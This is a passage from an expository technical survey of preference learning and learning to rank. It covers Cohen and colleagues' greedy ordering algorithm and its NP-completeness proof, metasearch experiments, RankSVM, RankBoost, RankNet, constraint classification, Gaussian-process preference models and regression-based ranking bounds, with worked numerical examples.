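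The best order of two items can depend on what else is in the list. With B present, the best order puts A above C, but without B it puts C above A, because PREF(C, A) = 0.55. A fixed utility function cannot reverse the order of two items in this way. Kamishima (2009), in *Object Ranking*, calls this relative ranking and considers it wrong for search and recommendation, since a preference for an apple over an orange should not depend on whether there is also a banana. It suits tasks such as arranging sentences in a summary of several documents, where the right place for a sentence depends on the others. By this argument, a utility function would fit the search application that Cohen and colleagues chose better.

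### Why the best order is hard to find

Even 20 items have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Cohen and colleagues prove that deciding whether an order reaches a given level of agreement is NP-complete. A proposed order is easy to check, but nobody knows of an algorithm that always finds a good enough order in polynomial time. Such an algorithm could be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time too. The result holds even if every expert sorts the items into only three levels.

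The proof starts from cyclic ordering, a puzzle already known to be NP-complete. Given a set of items and a list of triples, the task is to arrange the items so that each triple (a, b, c) appears in the order a, b, c or b, c, a or c, a, b, possibly with other items in between. Cohen and colleagues turn each triple into three experts of equal weight. One puts a above b, another b above c, and the third c above a, and each abstains on all other pairs. These preferences form a cycle, so no order can satisfy all three experts. The permitted arrangements satisfy two of them, and the reversed arrangements satisfy only one. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some order satisfies two experts for every triple, so a fast way to find the best order would also solve the puzzle quickly.

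These experts have two levels and can also abstain. The proof also covers experts that never abstain, by replacing each abstaining expert with a pair of three-level experts. Both experts in the pair rank a above b, but one ranks all other items below a and b and the other ranks them above, so their other votes cancel out.

With only two levels and no abstentions, the problem becomes easy. Such an expert is just a classifier that labels each item 1 or 0, for instance relevant or irrelevant. Its signed vote, R_i(u, v) − R_i(v, u), is always exactly f_i(u) − f_i(v). Adding up the weighted votes gives

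PREF(u, v) − PREF(v, u) = U(u) − U(v), where U(u) = w_1 f_1(u) + ... + w_N f_N(u)

The combined predicate is therefore equivalent to a utility function. Sorting by U gives an optimal order because it agrees with PREF on every pair.

An expert that assigns three items levels 2, 1 and 0 breaks this equality. Its signed vote is 1 for the top item over the middle one, 1 for the middle over the bottom, and 1 for the top over the bottom, where a difference of scores would give 2. The votes therefore fail the additivity test for signed preference strengths, and a weighted sum of such votes can produce cyclic preferences.

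### The greedy algorithm

Since an exact solution is impractical to compute for long lists, Cohen and colleagues propose an approximation. The potential of an item v is the sum of PREF(v, u) over all other items u, minus the sum of PREF(u, v). The algorithm puts the item with the highest potential at the top of the list, removes it, recalculates the potentials of the remaining items, and repeats.

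In the example with the four items and the experts f and g, using the original weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the values of PREF are as follows:

| Pair | PREF | PREF with the items swapped |
|---|---|---|
| b over a | 1 | 0 |
| b over c | 1 | 0 |
| b over d | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d over a | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| d over c | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| c over a | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The potential of b is (1 − 0) + (1 − 0) + (1/2 − 1/2) = 2. The algorithm runs as follows:

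| Stage | a | b | c | d | Next in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −9/4 | 2 | −5/4 | 3/2 | b |
| Without b | −5/4 | | −1/4 | 3/2 | d |
| Without b and d | −1/2 | | 1/2 | | c |

The resulting order is b, d, c, a. Its agreement is 5 out of a total weight of 6, which is the highest possible because the order never places a pair in the direction with the lower PREF value.

Sorting once by the starting potentials would have given the same list here, but recalculating them after each removal can change the order. In the cycle of A, B and C, the starting potentials are 0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.2 for C. Sorting by them gives A, C, B, with an agreement of 1.6. The greedy algorithm removes A and recalculates the potentials as 0.3 for B and −0.3 for C, so it finds the best order, A, B, C.

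The algorithm always achieves at least half the agreement of the best order. When it places an item, let a be the total PREF of that item over the other unplaced items, and d their total PREF over it. The order agrees with all of a and none of d. The potentials of all unplaced items, including this one, sum to zero, because each value of PREF counts once as a plus and once as a minus. The algorithm picks the item with the highest potential, so that item's potential, a − d, is at least zero. Each value of PREF counts toward a or d in exactly one step, so the total weight is the sum of a + d over all steps, which is at most twice the sum of a. The sum of a is the algorithm's agreement, and no order can agree with more than the total weight.

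This guarantee is modest. Cohen and colleagues point out that a much cruder method also achieves it, by drawing a random order and keeping either that order or its reverse, whichever agrees more with PREF. Every value of PREF agrees with one of the two, so the better one has at least half the total. The guarantee is also about agreement, while the bound on the final loss depends on disagreement. For the 100 pages above, half the total weight could go against the order, so DISAGREE could reach 2,475. Dividing by the 99 feedback pairs gives 25, which is useless as a limit on a loss between 0 and 1. Researchers proved stronger guarantees from 2007 onwards.

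For arbitrary values of PREF, the factor of two is the best possible guarantee for this algorithm. Suppose k items are each preferred to a central item, the central item is preferred to k + 2 others, and there are no other preferences. The central item has a potential of (k + 2) − k = 2, while each item above it has a potential of 1. The algorithm therefore places the central item first, which violates k preferences. It satisfies only k + 2, while the best order satisfies all 2k + 2. For k = 100, the algorithm satisfies 102 of 202 preferences, and the ratio approaches 1/2 as k grows.

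The example relies on pairs for which PREF is 0 in both directions. The learned PREF would instead be 1/2 in each direction for these pairs, so they would add the same amount to every order's agreement. For k = 100, the greedy order would then have about 99% of the best possible agreement, but it would still violate 100 clear preferences that the best order satisfies.

Other simple methods can do much worse. One repeatedly adopts the strongest remaining preference that doesn't create a cycle, and its agreement can fall short of the best possible by a factor proportional to the number of items. Researchers had developed good approximations for a closely related problem, eliminating a graph's cycles by removing edges with the least total weight. Those methods rely on linear programming, and Cohen and colleagues judged them complex to implement and slow in practice.

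### Separating the cycles

The example with the central item contains no cycles, so a simple sort that respects every preference would have solved it. Cohen and colleagues use this idea to improve the greedy algorithm. For each pair, they keep only the direction with the larger PREF and weight it by the difference between the two values. They drop the pair if the values are equal.

They then divide the items into strongly connected components. Two items belong to the same component if a chain of preferences leads from each to the other, so every cycle lies within one component. Preferences between components can't conflict, and every optimal order satisfies all of them. The improved algorithm orders the components by these preferences, then orders the items within each component, either with the greedy method or, if the component has at most about five items, by trying every order.

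In the paper's illustration with four items, b is a component on its own, and a, c and d form a cycle. Only the six orders of a, c and d need checking, instead of the 24 orders of all four, and the resulting order is b, c, d, a. In the worst case, all the items belong to one component, and the improvement makes no difference.

### Tests on random graphs

Cohen and colleagues tested the ordering algorithms on 10,000 random graphs of each size. They drew PREF(u, v) uniformly between 0 and 1 and set PREF(v, u) to 1 − PREF(u, v). They compared the algorithms with a randomised method that drew ten orders per item (90 for nine items) and kept the best of these orders and their reverses. The improved algorithm used the greedy method rather than an exhaustive search within components.

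For three to nine items, the best order could be found by trying every possible order. Each method was scored by the weight of the preferences it satisfied, as a share of the weight that the best order satisfied. The weight for each pair was the difference between its two PREF values. This is a stricter test than total agreement because it gives no credit for weight that every order collects. The improved algorithm came within about 5% of the optimum and often reached it. With six or more items, the plain greedy algorithm also beat the randomised method and took much less time.

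The advantage over the randomised method was larger in tests with up to 30 items. The experimenters could not compute the best order for these tests, so they measured the satisfied weight against the total weight instead. The two greedy versions performed almost identically on large graphs, because large random graphs nearly always form a single component. Real preferences may have more structure. The average component in the search experiments had fewer than five items, so separating the cycles should help more there than it did on the random graphs.

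### The metasearch experiments

The main application was metasearch, or combining the results of several searches. Cohen and colleagues set the tasks of finding the home pages of machine-learning researchers and those of universities. Each expert was a different way of phrasing a query to the search engine AltaVista. One searched for a researcher's name with the words "machine" and "learning" and required the surname to appear on the page. Another searched for a university's name with "home page" in the title.

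There were 16 experts for the researcher queries and 22 for the university queries. Each expert returned its top 30 pages. The first page scored 30, the second 29 and so on, and any page the expert didn't return scored 0. The tests used only queries for which at least one expert had found the right page, 210 for researchers and 290 for universities.

Cohen and colleagues simulated the feedback from the known home pages. Under full feedback, the right page was preferred to every other page. Under click feedback, it was preferred only to the pages above it in the system's list, as if a user had scanned from the top and clicked on the right page. They acknowledge that real feedback would be noisier, since people skip judgements, make mistakes and click on wrong pages.

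For each query, they trained the system on all the other queries and recorded where it placed the right page. Click feedback depends on what the partly trained system shows, so it varies with the order of the training queries. They repeated the training with 100 random orders and took the median position. The table gives the results for β = 0.5. "Top 10" is the number of queries for which the right page was among the first ten. For the average rank, any position beyond 30 counts as 31. The plain query is the name of the person or university. The last row for each task shows the best expert for each measure separately.

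| Task and method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 30 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers (210 queries)** | | | | |
| Learned, full feedback | 114 | 185 | 198 | 4.9 |
| Learned, click feedback | 93 | 185 | 198 | 4.9 |
| Plain query | 89 | 165 | 176 | 7.7 |
| Best expert on each measure | 119 | 182 | 194 | 5.3 |
| **Universities (290 queries)** | | | | |
| Learned, full feedback | 111 | 225 | 253 | 7.8 |
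| Learned, click feedback | 87 | 229 | 259 | 7.8 |
| Plain query | 79 | 157 | 191 | 14.4 |
| Best expert on each measure | 112 | 223 | 249 | 8.0 |

The learned system beat the plain query, reducing the average rank by 36% for researchers and 46% for universities. Its advantage over the best expert was small, but that comparison is demanding because the best expert for each measure can be picked only once the results are known. Click feedback worked as well as full feedback except in putting the right page first, which it did for 93 researchers instead of 114 and for 87 universities instead of 111.

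Cohen and colleagues also compared the system with each expert query by query. With full feedback and moderate values of β, it did better than 14 of the 16 researcher experts and 21 of the 22 university experts, with more than 99.9% confidence. It also tended to beat the remaining three, but not significantly. With click feedback, it was significantly better than all but three of the researcher experts and all but two of the university experts. These results fit the theoretical bound, which also compares the system with single experts, and show that the greedy algorithm is good enough to preserve what PREF has learned.

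Cohen and colleagues compared the system only with individual experts, not with a learned utility function, so their experiments do not show whether a predicate works better than a utility function. They could have compared it with a weighted sum of the experts' scores from 0 to 30, which would have given each page a single number to sort by. Kamishima notes that sorting n items takes time proportional to n log n, against n² for the greedy algorithm. Kamishima and colleagues later compared several object-ranking methods, including this one, and found several differences in accuracy, but Kamishima concluded that the choice should depend mainly on the task.

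Schapire and Singer returned to the same search data with a method that learns a single score. Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) present it in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* as a way to avoid the NP-complete ordering problem. They regard it as complementary to Hedge, because Hedge updates its weights after every query, while the new method suits cases where all the training data are available at the start.

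## Scores learned by classifying pairs, 1998 to 2005

RankBoost, the single-score method of Freund and colleagues, first appeared in 1998, and several other single-score methods followed over the next few years. They all turn each comparison into a labelled example for an ordinary two-class learner, a technique called augmented binary classification. The learner decides which item of a pair is preferred, but training produces a score for individual items.

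### From a comparison to a labelled example

A linear score has the form U(a) = w·a, where a is the list of an item's features, w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The judgement "a over b" requires w·a > w·b, or equivalently w·(a − b) > 0. The difference a − b therefore becomes an example with the label +1, and b − a becomes an example with the label −1. Both impose the same inequality on w. As in Springall's regression, there is no constant term, so a linear classifier can look for a plane through the origin that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

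The comparisons can come from ratings. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer started from documents graded "relevant", "partially relevant" or "irrelevant". These grades have an order but no defined distance between them, so they suit neither ordinary classification, which ignores the order, nor regression, which needs distances. Herbrich and colleagues paired every two documents with different grades. Two relevant, three partially relevant and five irrelevant documents yield 6 + 10 + 15 = 31 comparisons. The share of pairs that a grading rule misorders is proportional to its error rate as a classifier of those pairs, so reducing one also reduces the other.

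### Fitting the score with a margin

Many weight vectors may satisfy all the inequalities. Herbrich and colleagues chose among them with a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. Thorsten Joachims applied the same idea to search engines in 2002 under the name Ranking SVM, now often written RankSVM. The task is to

minimise ½ w·w + C × (the sum of all ξ_ab)

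subject to w·(a − b) ≥ 1 − ξ_ab and ξ_ab ≥ 0 for every comparison "a over b".

In each pair, the winner should score at least 1 more than the loser. The slack ξ_ab is the amount by which a pair falls short of this, and the constant C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. The term ½ w·w is needed because otherwise multiplying all the weights by 100 would widen every gap without improving the order.

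In the earlier example, drink A has a sweetness of 6 and an acidity of 2, and drink B has 4 and 1. If drink D has a sweetness of 5 and an acidity of 0, and a taster prefers A to B and D to A, the difference vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, −2). The shortest weight vector w that gives both pairs a gap of at least 1 is (1, −1), so the score is sweetness minus acidity, and D, A and B score 5, 4 and 3. D is therefore 2 above B. If the taster then confirmed that preference, the weights would stay the same, because the pair already exceeds the required gap. If another taster preferred B to A, no weights could satisfy both tasters, and the slacks of the two contradictory comparisons would add up to at least 2.

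In this example w is the sum of the two difference vectors. In general it is a weighted sum of them, in which pairs that exceed the required gap have a weight of zero. This makes non-linear scores possible. One replaces the product of two items' features with a kernel K, a function that measures how similar two items are, and the score becomes

U(x) = the sum of α_ab × [K(a, x) − K(b, x)] over all comparisons "a over b"

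where the α_ab are the non-negative weights found in training. An item scores highly if it resembles past winners more than past losers.

To predict grades as well as an order, Herbrich and colleagues placed a threshold between neighbouring grades, halfway between the closest training items on either side. They tested the method on 107 documents that a medical database had returned for a question about hormone therapy, training on 6 to 24 graded documents and ordering the rest. It misordered fewer pairs than a support vector machine that treated the three grades as unrelated classes. On artificial data with five grades, it also learned faster than the classifier, but support vector regression did almost as well. Herbrich and colleagues attribute this to the regression's error tolerance, which happened to match the spacing of the grade boundaries.

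### RankSVM on a library search engine

In a search engine, each comparison applies to one query, so the features describe how well a document matches that query. The comparisons can come from clicks, by treating a clicked result as preferred to the skipped results above it, as in the feedback that Cohen and colleagues simulated. In *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search*, Joachims reports that a RankSVM trained on a few hundred queries from a focused group of users outperformed Google for that group.

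Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, found that the click rule agreed with human judges on 78% of pairs, while two judges agreed with each other on 86%. Radlinski and Joachims also drew comparisons from sequences of related queries. Someone who searches for "Lexis Nexus", corrects it to "Lexis Nexis" and then clicks on a page presumably prefers that page to the results of the misspelled query.

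They ran the experiment on the search engine of the Cornell University library, which covered more than 13,500 web pages. Between June and December 2004 they recorded 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks, and used six rules to turn these records into 120,134 comparisons. Some features gave a document's position in the original search results. Others linked particular query words to particular documents, so training could raise a page's score for a query it answers even if the page doesn't contain the query's words.

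Almost all the comparisons drawn from clicks favoured a page over others higher up the list, since a click on the top result seldom adds new information. Because of this bias, a score that simply reversed the original list would have satisfied most of these comparisons. Radlinski and Joachims prevented such a reversal by requiring the weight of every position feature to exceed a positive minimum, so that a page kept its old place unless the clicks provided enough evidence to move it.

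The test ran from December 2004 to February 2005. They merged two rankings into one list and compared how many of the results users clicked came from each. To avoid favouring either ranking, they chose at random which one supplied the first result.

| Rankings compared | Learned ranking better | Other ranking better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with query chains, against the original | 392 (32%) | 239 (20%) | 579 (47%) |
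| Learned with query chains, against learned without them | 211 (17%) | 160 (13%) | 855 (70%) |

Both differences are significant at the 99% level. It is unclear how much RankSVM itself contributed to the improvement over the original ranking, because the original had no features linking words to documents. The improvement from query chains is easier to interpret, because the two learned scores had the same form and differed only in their training comparisons. Both learned scores were utility functions, so the experiment did not test whether a predicate would have done better.

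### Constraint classification

Subtracting features doesn't work directly in label ranking, because the features describe the voter, not the candidates. Har-Peled, Roth and Zimak solved this in 2002 in *Constraint Classification for Multiclass Classification and Ranking* by extending a construction Nils Nilsson had described for ordinary classification in 1965.

Each label i has its own weights w_i and its own score w_i·x. "Label i over label j" therefore means w_i·x − w_j·x > 0. To express this as a single product, one joins all the weight vectors into one long vector, and builds an equally long example with x in the block for label i, −x in the block for label j, and zeros elsewhere. With three labels and a voter described by x = (1, 2), the examples have six entries:

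| Preference | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 over label 2 | (1, 2, −1, −2, 0, 0) | (−1, −2, 1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Label 2 over label 3 | (0, 0, 1, 2, −1, −2) | (0, 0, −1, −2, 1, 2) |
| Label 1 over label 3 | (1, 2, 0, 0, −1, −2) | (−1, −2, 0, 0, 1, 2) |

The positive examples in the first two rows add up to the positive example in the last row, so any weights that satisfy "1 over 2" and "2 over 3" for this voter also satisfy "1 over 3".

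Any linear classifier can learn from these examples. Har-Peled and colleagues used the perceptron, which goes through the data repeatedly and changes the weights only when the preferred label does not score higher than the other. It then adds x to the preferred label's weights and subtracts x from the other's.

Suppose voter (1, 2) prefers label 1 to label 3, and voter (2, 1) prefers label 3 to label 1. All weights start at zero, so the two labels tie for the first voter. The update sets w_1 to (1, 2) and w_3 to (−1, −2). For the second voter, label 1 then scores 4 and label 3 scores −4, although this voter prefers label 3. The next update changes w_1 to (−1, 1) and w_3 to (1, −1). Label 1 now scores 1 and label 3 scores −1 for the first voter, and these scores are reversed for the second. Both orderings match the voters' preferences, so the algorithm stops.

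Label 2 still has weights of zero, so the learner ranks it in the middle for both voters, although neither has expressed an opinion about it. The learner always returns a complete ranking, even when it is given only partial information about one.

Ordinary classification fits the same scheme, with the correct label preferred to each of the others. The usual alternative, one-versus-all, trains a separate classifier to distinguish each label from the rest. This can fail even when suitable scores exist. Suppose items have one feature, t, and those of classes P, Q and R lie at t = −2, 0 and 2. No single cut-off separates Q from the other two classes, but the correct class always scores highest if the scores are −t for P, 1 for Q and t for R.

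Har-Peled and colleagues compared constraint classification with one-versus-all training on six standard datasets and one artificial one, using a perceptron network with one linear score per label for both. Constraint classification made fewer errors. But in preliminary tests on language tasks such as tagging parts of speech, they found no significant difference, even with about three million examples. They had expected an advantage there too, and could only conjecture that language problems suit the one-versus-all approach. Since both methods can represent exactly the same scores, any difference in their errors comes from training.

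### Exponential and logistic losses

RankBoost builds its score H from many crude rankings. In film recommendation, a crude ranking might give a film 1 if another viewer liked it better than some reference film, and 0 otherwise. RankBoost minimises the weighted average, over all comparisons "a over b", of

exp(−(H(a) − H(b)))

This is at least 1 for every pair that H misorders or ties, and positive for all others, so its average is an upper bound on the weighted share of misordered pairs.

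RankBoost works in rounds. In each round it chooses a crude ranking, adds a multiple of it to H, and then increases the weight of the pairs that this ranking got wrong, so that the next round concentrates on them. Suppose there are four comparisons with a weight of 1/4 each, and the chosen ranking gets three right and one wrong. The best multiple is ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55. The algorithm multiplies each correct pair's weight by e^−0.55 and the incorrect pair's by e^0.55. After rescaling, the incorrect pair has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. Freund and colleagues let the feedback mark some comparisons as more important than others and do not require it to be transitive. In their tests on film ratings, RankBoost clearly beat nearest-neighbour and regression methods.

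RankNet, which Christopher Burges and colleagues published in 2005, computes the score with a neural network. Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Analogy-Based Preference Learning with Kernels*, describe its loss as logistic. If item a is preferred to item b, the loss is

ln(1 + exp(−σ(s_a − s_b)))

where s_a and s_b are the network's scores for the two items, and σ is a fixed scale. RankNet is therefore a Bradley–Terry model, like Tesauro's network with a logistic output unit. Training passes both items through the network and adjusts its weights by gradient descent, meaning many small steps that each reduce the loss.

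The three methods differ in what they charge for a pair, depending on how far the winner's score exceeds the loser's:

| Winner's score minus loser's | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankSVM: max(0, 1 − gap) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RankBoost: exp(−gap) | 20.1 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| RankNet with σ = 1: ln(1 + exp(−gap)) | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

RankBoost's loss rises steeply for badly misordered pairs. When the preferred item scores 3 below the other, the pair adds about 20 times as much loss as a tie, compared with about four times for the other two methods. A few mistaken judgements can therefore distort RankBoost's score more. RankSVM's loss is zero once the preferred item leads by at least 1, while the losses of the other two methods keep falling slightly as the lead grows.

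The losses also give the gaps between scores different meanings. Suppose there are only two items, their scores can take any value, and large weights are not penalized. If one item wins three comparisons out of four, RankNet's loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the log-odds of winning. RankBoost's is lowest at half that, 0.55, and RankSVM's at exactly 1. If the item wins 99 times out of 100, the first two gaps grow to 4.60 and 2.30, but RankSVM's is still 1. The RankSVM gap therefore shows which item wins more often, but not how much more often. This doesn't matter for a search engine that only needs an order, but it makes RankSVM scores a poor basis for predicting how often one item will beat another.

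### Gaussian processes and uncertainty about the score

All these methods return one score per item, with no measure of how much evidence supports it. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, instead calculate a probability distribution over possible score functions. They start from a Gaussian process, which assigns every set of items a joint normal distribution of scores. A kernel sets the correlations between scores, so similar items probably have similar scores.

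Each comparison then makes some score functions more probable than others. Chu and Ghahramani calculate by how much using the formula of Thurstone's Case V, with σ as the size of the random errors, though they present it as a new likelihood function. The updated distribution is no longer normal, so they approximate it by finding the most probable scores, a problem with a single solution, and fitting a normal distribution around them. Benavoli and Azzimonti report that later work identified the exact distribution as a skewed relative of the Gaussian process and found an efficient way to sample from it.

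For a new pair r and s, the prediction is

P(r over s) = Φ((μ_r − μ_s) / √(2σ² + V))

where μ_r and μ_s are the expected scores and V is the variance of the difference between the two scores. The less the system knows about the difference, the larger V is and the closer the prediction moves to 1/2.

Suppose Alice, who compares room temperatures, has made only one comparison and preferred 20 °C to 16 °C. Let the correlation between the scores of two temperatures d degrees apart be exp(−d²/8), which is 0.88 for one degree and 0.14 for four, and let √2σ = 1. The approximation then gives these predictions:

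| Pair | Expected difference in score | Variance V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C over 16 °C | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 21 °C over 17 °C | 0.57 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| 30 °C over 26 °C | 0.00 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

Treating the most probable scores as certain would give 0.76 for the first pair. Accounting for the variance lowers this to 0.69, because one comparison doesn't justify that much confidence. For 30 °C and 26 °C, Alice's answer leaves V unchanged. If she had compared those two temperatures 100 times and chosen each 50 times, the probability would also be 0.50, but V would be small. V therefore distinguishes a tie from a lack of data. Chu and Ghahramani suggest using this to choose the next comparison to request, picking the one expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

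Computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, not with the number of comparisons. Alice's 16 temperatures need a 16 × 16 matrix even if she compares all 120 pairs, whereas RankSVM has one α_ab for each comparison. For label ranking, Chu and Ghahramani use a separate Gaussian process for each label and sort the labels by expected score.

Chu and Ghahramani tested their Gaussian process method against constraint classification with a support vector machine on five datasets previously used for regression. This again compared two ways of learning a utility function. The support vector machine needed a search over 49 combinations of settings, then a finer search over 81 more, using five-fold cross-validation to choose between them. The Gaussian process adjusted its settings during training by maximising the probability of the observed comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani conclude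 that the results confirm the method's usefulness.

### Classifiers or utility functions?

Researchers classify these methods differently. Hüllermeier and colleagues list constraint classification under utility functions, and Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier list RankSVM and RankNet there too. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) separate methods that learn a utility function from those that use augmented binary classification. They put the work of Herbrich's, Har-Peled's and Cohen's groups in the second category. Benavoli and Azzimonti keep the same grouping in 2026 and describe the second category as an approach "not based on utility functions".

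One side sorts the methods by how they train, and the other sorts them by what they produce. *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) mentions both the training and the output in one sentence, which describes a mapping from objects to utility values that is "thus classifying pairs of objects".

Which preferences a method can represent depends only on its output. All five methods output scores, so their preferences are always transitive. RankSVM learns a single score, RankBoost sums crude rankings, RankNet uses a network, and constraint classification learns a separate score for each label. The Gaussian process always predicts that the item with the higher expected score wins. Contradictory or cyclic training data don't make the learned preferences intransitive, because they affect only which score the method learns. By this criterion, Hüllermeier's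 side is right about RankSVM, RankNet and constraint classification, while the method of Cohen and colleagues belongs with the predicates.

Herbrich and colleagues recognised that restricting the output to a score can reduce accuracy, because the best possible classifier of pairs may not be transitive, even if the data are grades. Suppose item A gets a grade of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B gets 1, 6 or 8, and C gets 3, 5 or 7, all independently. Then A gets a higher grade than B with probability 5/9, B than C with probability 5/9, and C than A with probability 5/9. The best predictions for the three pairs form a cycle, which no score can reproduce.

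Augmented binary classification can also produce a true predicate, if the learner receives the pair in a form that doesn't reduce to a difference of scores. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the choice with two kernels for comparing one pair, (a, b), with another, (a′, b′):

K(a, a′) − K(a, b′) − K(b, a′) + K(b, b′)

K(a, a′) K(b, b′) − K(a, b′) K(b, a′)

A classifier with the upper kernel learns a difference of scores. RankSVM uses this kernel, and placing a Gaussian process on the utility function also produces it. Tapio Pahikkala and colleagues introduced the lower kernel in 2010. A classifier with this kernel is antisymmetric but need not be transitive.

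For items with two features, and with ordinary products in place of K, the lower kernel gives a predicate of the form Q(a, b) = c(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁), where training determines the number c. A judge may prefer A = (1, 0) to B = (−1, 1), B to C = (0, −1), and C to A. With c = 1, Q is 1 for all three preferences, so the classifier reproduces the whole cycle. The difference vectors for these preferences are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), which add up to zero, so any linear score must get at least one preference wrong or predict three ties.

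## Scores learned by regression on ratings, 2001 to 2011

Herbrich and colleagues turned documents' grades into pairs before training. A learner can also predict the grades themselves. In web search, for example, a professional editor grades each page from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect) for a given query, and the learner fits a function f from the page's features x to its grade y. Least-squares regression chooses the function that minimises

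the sum of (f(x) − y)² over all graded pages

If f is flexible enough and the data are unlimited, f(x) is the average grade that editors would give a page with features x. This makes f a utility function learned without comparisons.

In a tutorial on learning to rank, Liu (2009) shares Herbrich and colleagues' objection that grades are not quantities. Squared error penalizes predicting 6 for a perfect page, graded 4, as much as predicting 2, although the 6 would not harm the ranking.

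### Learned thresholds

Ordinal regression uses the order of the grades but not the distances between them. Crammer and Singer (2001) presented an early online method, PRank, in *Pranking with Ranking*. They also designed it to avoid training on pairs, which is slow when there are many items.

PRank gives each item a linear score w·x and uses thresholds to divide the possible scores into intervals, one for each grade. With five grades, there are four thresholds. An item gets grade 1 if its score is below the first threshold, grade 2 if it lies between the first and second, and so on. PRank learns the weights and thresholds together, changing them only when it predicts a wrong grade.

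Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a film scores −0.5, so PRank predicts a 1. The viewer gives the film a 4, which means its score should have been above the first three thresholds. PRank lowers each of those thresholds by 1, to −1, 0 and 1, and adds x to the weights three times, once per threshold. If x·x = 0.4, the film's score rises by 1.2 to 0.7. PRank would now predict a 3, which is one grade too low instead of three.

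Crammer and Singer prove an upper bound on PRank's total error, counted in grades. The bound applies when some set of weights and thresholds, with squares adding up to 1, grades every item correctly and keeps every score at least γ away from every threshold. With k grades and no feature vector longer than R, the total error is at most (k − 1)(R² + 1)/γ². For five grades, R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 800, however many items there are.

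They also tested PRank on film ratings with six grades, predicting a randomly chosen viewer's ratings from those of other viewers. Over 500 repetitions, its average error was significantly lower than that of online least-squares regression, and consistently lower than that of a perceptron that treated the grades as unrelated classes. The test measured how accurately PRank predicted the grades, not how well it ordered the films. After training, the order depends only on the score w·x, and the thresholds only convert scores into grades.

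### Accurate ratings and correct orders

Good regression and good ranking are different goals. Suppose two items have true scores of 3 and 2:

| Predictions | Mean squared error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 and 2.6 | 0.36 | Wrong |
| 5 and 1 | 2.5 | Right |

The small errors in the first row add up to more than the gap of 1 between the items, while the large errors in the second row widen the gap.

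Classification has a similar problem. If one page in 100 is relevant, a classifier that labels every page irrelevant is 99% accurate but doesn't rank the pages. *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss* (2011) notes that a small classification error does not guarantee a small ranking error, especially when one class is much larger than the other.

### From regression error to ranking loss

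Regression guarantees a good order if its errors are small enough. Two items whose true scores differ by 1 can change places only if the errors in their predicted scores add up to at least 1. *Subset Ranking Using Regression* (Cossock and Zhang, 2006) extended this idea to whole lists.

They measured the quality of a list by its discounted cumulated gain, or DCG. This is c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + ..., where y₁ is the grade of the first item, y₂ that of the second, and the weights c₁, c₂, ... never increase down the list. A common choice is c_i = 1/log₂(1 + i), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.5 and so on. Let f*(x) be an item's expected grade. Sorting by f* gives the highest expected DCG, and for any other score f,

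DCG(order by f*) − DCG(order by f) ≤ √(2 × the sum of c_i²) × √(the sum of (f(x) − f*(x))²)

where both DCGs use expected grades.

The proof compares two versions of DCG, one computed from expected grades and the other from predicted grades. Sorting by f maximizes predicted DCG, so the learned order's predicted DCG is at least as high as the best order's. Switching between versions changes an order's DCG by at most the weighted sum of the errors. Each item's error counts only once, because only overestimates can inflate the learned order's predicted DCG and only underestimates can lower the best order's. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the weighted sum by the product of square roots.

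For the two items above, predictions of 2.4 and 2.6 lose 0.37 of DCG, and the bound on this loss is 1.42. Predictions of 5 and 1 lose no DCG, but the bound is 3.74.

The errors in this guarantee are differences from the expected grade, not from one editor's grade. If editors disagree, even a perfect f has a positive squared error on their actual grades, so the guarantee requires the regret to approach zero, not the squared error. It also requires the learner to use a class of functions that can come close to f*.

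The regression must predict the same quantity that DCG adds up. Suppose page D always gets a 3, while page E gets a 4 from 60% of editors and a 0 from the rest. D has the higher average grade, 3 against 2.4. But search engines often replace the grade y with 2^y − 1 to reward excellent pages more, and E then has the higher average, 9 against 7. Regression on the original grades would rank D above E, which is the wrong order for DCG with the transformed grades.

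Finally, an item's expected grade may depend on the rest of the list. *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, the extended version of Cossock and Zhang's paper, gives an example with three items. Item a gets a higher grade than b when the two appear together, b gets a higher grade than c, and c gets a higher grade than a. No score that ignores the rest of the list can reproduce this cycle, and finding the best compromise is NP-hard in general. This problem does not arise if editors grade each page independently of the others.

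The bound is also loose. Liu illustrates this with a similar bound for classifiers that predict grades. Four pages have grades of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the classifier predicts 3, 2, 1 and 0. The order is perfect, but the bound on the ranking loss is 1.15, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. Regression has the same problem, because squared error ignores where in the list an error occurs.

Cossock and Zhang therefore derived a refined bound for measures that count only the top of the list. The learner must estimate the best items accurately, but it only has to avoid overestimating the others enough to lift them to the top. Their training method gives relevant pages more weight and adds a penalty for overestimating poor ones. Yahoo's search engine used a variation of this method.

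### Ratings on different scales

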